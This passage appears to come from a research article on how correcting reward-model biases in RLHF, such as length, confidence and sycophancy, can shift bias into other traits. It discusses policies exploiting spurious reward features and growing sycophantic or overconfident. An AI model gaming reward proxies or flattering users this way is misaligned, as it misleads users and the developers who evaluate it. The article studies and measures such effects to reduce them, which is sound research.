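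| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four policies use the same reward and the same correction, so every score on the test set is the same.

The classification counts any change in another spurious trait, including a decrease. In the row labelled harmful substitution, confidence falls along with length, so the policy hasn't swapped one bias for another in the ordinary sense. If confidence were negatively correlated with length, it would rise instead, and the proof would still hold.

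The theorem shows that a test set can mislead, but not how often. Its result also depends on the test answers differing from the policy's own. If the trainer scores answers from the starting policy instead, they can reweight those answers to estimate what the trained policies would write. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

### A length penalty that raised confidence

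Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using a Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each setting four times.

With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, but accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but its confidence predicted correctness less well. The chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Without the penalty, training left accuracy and confidence at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes.

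The researchers argue that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt because they take up space. Fein and colleagues had found that many reward models already favour answers without hedging. It is less clear that this explains the 15-point loss of accuracy. A model that writes less may also reason less before it answers, so brevity itself could lower accuracy.

The penalty may also have been too large. The researchers fixed its size instead of estimating how much the reward favoured length, and the developers of this family of reward models had already curated their data to reduce length bias. A trainer can check this by trying smaller penalties. If quality recovers at one of them, the original penalty was too large. If they all lower quality, the trait probably carried real information about quality.

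Sycophancy did not change significantly in this experiment, although other evidence suggested it might. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and prompt. Correlations like this show which traits a length correction could affect, but the effect on a trained policy has to be measured.

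### Corrections that passed their own tests

Lamparth and colleagues also tested the local regression method with five reward models, using best-of-n selection. The method appears to have worked: across all answers in the AlpacaEval benchmark, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt. After the correction, the four most advanced reward models had negative correlations with length within prompts, and three of these were stronger than before. On GSM8K, the correlations within prompts were positive for all five models after the correction, and larger than before for the four most advanced.

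The pooled correlation doesn't show this because it also includes differences between prompts. Rewards for different prompts have no common scale, as Demir and colleagues pointed out, so some of what a pooled regression subtracts is unrelated to the choice between two answers to the same prompt. A simple improvement is to subtract each prompt's average from both the reward and the length before running the regression.

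The effect on quality varied. The length-adjusted win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points with one reward model. Fein and colleagues had proposed a different correction, which removes a direction from the reward model's internal representation. That correction improved quality with four of the five reward models.

The researchers then examined 30 published methods for reducing bias. The reported results were too incomplete to show that any of them removed a bias without moving it elsewhere, though many may work well. Five lowered quality in at least one setting, two of them in the researchers' own tests. Another 12 improved the trained policy, but their effect on its other spurious traits was not reported. The remaining 13 were published without any measurement of the policy's quality.

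Lamparth and colleagues propose optimising against the corrected reward, either by best-of-n or with a short training run, and then measuring the resulting outputs. Developers should report quality and at least length, confidence and sycophancy, for two or more starting policies from different model families. They should also report the spread of the rewards before and after the correction. Halving every reward has the same effect on training as doubling the penalty for moving away from the original policy, so a change in spread can look like a change in bias. A method that passes the test could still have shifted a trait that nobody measured.

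### Do newer methods pass?

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) corrects a reward model for up to four of seven traits, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. For each trait, it finds a direction in the reward model's final layer that varies with the trait, then reduces that direction's weight in the reward. The correction is as strong as possible without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, the method uses the answers and their rewards to choose which traits to correct, without data on which answers people preferred.

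Across five reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks. Fine-tuning the same reward models on edited pairs raised it by only 2.0, 4.2 and 3.5 points. But the benchmark with the 18-point gain contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, so a reward model that always scored the shorter answer higher would get 100% on it.

Policy training results are therefore more informative. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train two models on the original and corrected versions of one reward model, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers.

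| Policy and reward | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, corrected reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
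| Llama-3.2-3B, corrected reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Verbosity and sycophancy were lower with the corrected reward than with the original, and quality was equal or better. This is good evidence that a correction can work across two model families. It doesn't fully meet the proposed test, because the measures don't include confidence, the trait that rose in the length-penalty experiment. The quality scores also came from a judge rather than a check against known answers, and a judge might miss a confidently wrong answer.

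*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* has stronger evidence on quality but less on traits. Its method splits the reward model's representation into two parts and calculates the reward from only one of them. A second network tries to predict preferences from the other part, and training removes the information that lets it do so. After reinforcement learning with this reward, a mathematics model scored 74.0% on two familiar benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for a model trained on a standard reward. The reward also varied less with length and was less affected by a stock opening phrase, but these effects were measured on the reward model, not on the trained policy's outputs.

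A competing method in the same experiments shows why the policy has to be tested as well as the reward model. The method's reward model, which used an information bottleneck to filter out irrelevant features, chose the better solution 66.1% of the time, almost as often as the standard reward model (67.9%). Yet the policy trained with it scored 48.0%, down from 66.9% before reinforcement learning.

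None of these methods has yet passed the whole test. Shinoda and colleagues measured win rates and length after training Llama and Gemma models. The neuron method usually improved win rates, but they did not report how confidence or sycophancy changed in the trained models. The main result for Selective Tie Learning is lower reliance on the targeted trait, which leaves open what happened to other traits.

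### A correction that changes its own data

A corrected reward trains a policy that writes different outputs, and the trait may relate differently to reward in those outputs. An economist who adjusts wages for schooling doesn't change anyone's schooling, so the adjustment remains valid if the regression includes the right variables. The Lucas critique is a closer parallel in economics. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one government policy may not hold under another, because people adapt.

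This can happen even if the correction is exactly right at first. The earlier filter, for example, favours length only among bad answers. It accepts 80% of good answers, 30% of long bad ones and 10% of short bad ones. Of the original 1,000 answers, it accepts 50% of the long ones and 38% of the short ones, so the trainer lowers the acceptance probability of every long answer by 0.06 and raises that of every short one by 0.06. Both groups now pass 44% of the time. Any audit of the original answers would find no preference for length, and after one round exactly half of the kept answers are long.

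As training continues, the bad answers disappear, and so does the bias that the correction was meant to cancel. Among good answers, short ones now pass 86% of the time and long ones 74%. If the policy imitates the kept answers perfectly each round, after ten rounds only 18% of its answers are long. Without the correction, the share of long answers would eventually have returned to 50%.

If the trainer re-estimates the correction each round from the current policy's outputs, the share of long answers stays at 50%. This works because the trainer measures length each time. Traits it doesn't measure can still shift in either direction.
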